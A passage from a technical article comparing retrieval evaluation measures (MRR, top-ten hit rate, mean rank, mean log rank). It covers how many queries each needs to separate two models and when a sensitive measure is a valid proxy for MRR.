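| p varies | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.65 | unusable |

The share of queries with a relevant result in first place always needs more queries than MRR to separate two models, because it treats second place and 500th place alike. The share with a relevant result in the top ten is efficient for weak models, which often miss the top ten. Under the geometric model, it is useless for comparing two strong models, because both almost never miss.

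The mean rank needs the fewest queries in the first three rows, and no other score can do better in the geometric model. But this advantage depends on the model having hardly any very low ranks, and when p varies, the mean rank is infinite. The mean log rank is much less affected by low ranks and saves about a third of the queries when p varies. Both measures need an assumed position for every miss.

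Changing the measure barely helps for models near the top of the scale. At p = 0.9, the best possible measure requires only 5% fewer queries than MRR.

### Does the extra sensitivity matter to users?

A meaningless measure can easily be sensitive. The average length of the titles in the results, for example, might distinguish two search engines after a handful of queries without showing which is better. The mean log rank has a milder version of this problem. Moving an answer from 1,000th place to 500th improves its log rank by 0.69, the same as moving it from second place to first. Few users would notice the move from 1,000th to 500th. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results show statistical sensitivity, not agreement with what users prefer.

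A sensitive measure can still be useful as a proxy, if the order it gives usually matches the order on the target measure. How close the match must be depends on the size of the test. Suppose the target is MRR and a proxy needs half as many queries. In the joint example with 200 queries, MRR gives the wrong order 14.7% of the time. Sampling noise would reverse the proxy's own order only 6.9% of the time. But if the proxy's true order is the opposite of MRR's for a share d of similar pairs, its total error rate is about

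6.9% + 0.86d.

The proxy is therefore better than MRR only if d is below 9%. With 1,000 queries, MRR is wrong about 1% of the time, and d has to be below 0.9%. Proxies are most useful when queries are scarce, such as during development.

Diaz ran such a check by removing queries at random and comparing the order of systems on the remaining queries with their MRR order on the full set. The size version of lexicographic precision predicted the full MRR order as well as MRR on the reduced set did, or slightly better. This is a fairly strong result, because MRR had the advantage that the full-set MRR included the same queries. But the improvement in prediction is much smaller than the increase in significantly different pairs on some test sets, so many of the extra significant differences may reflect later answers rather than MRR. The sign version agreed less well with MRR.

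In another test, Diaz hid the first correct answer in each ranking and used the later ones to predict which ranking had the higher reciprocal rank. The prediction was right for 84% to 93% of untied pairs on the TREC document search test sets, but for only 59% to 79% on three recommendation datasets.

General agreement between two measures is weaker evidence that one can serve as a proxy for the other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) leaves MRR out of its main results because it tracked NDCG@10 "within noise". Two measures can agree this closely overall and still order the closest pairs of models differently, and those pairs need the most queries. Evaluators should therefore check a proxy on pairs about as close as the ones they want to compare, using a test set large enough to establish the order on the target measure.

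If a retrieval model passes ten documents to a language model that uses them equally well in any order, the share of queries with the answer in the top ten is a better measure than MRR, even if it takes 15 times as many queries to separate two models.
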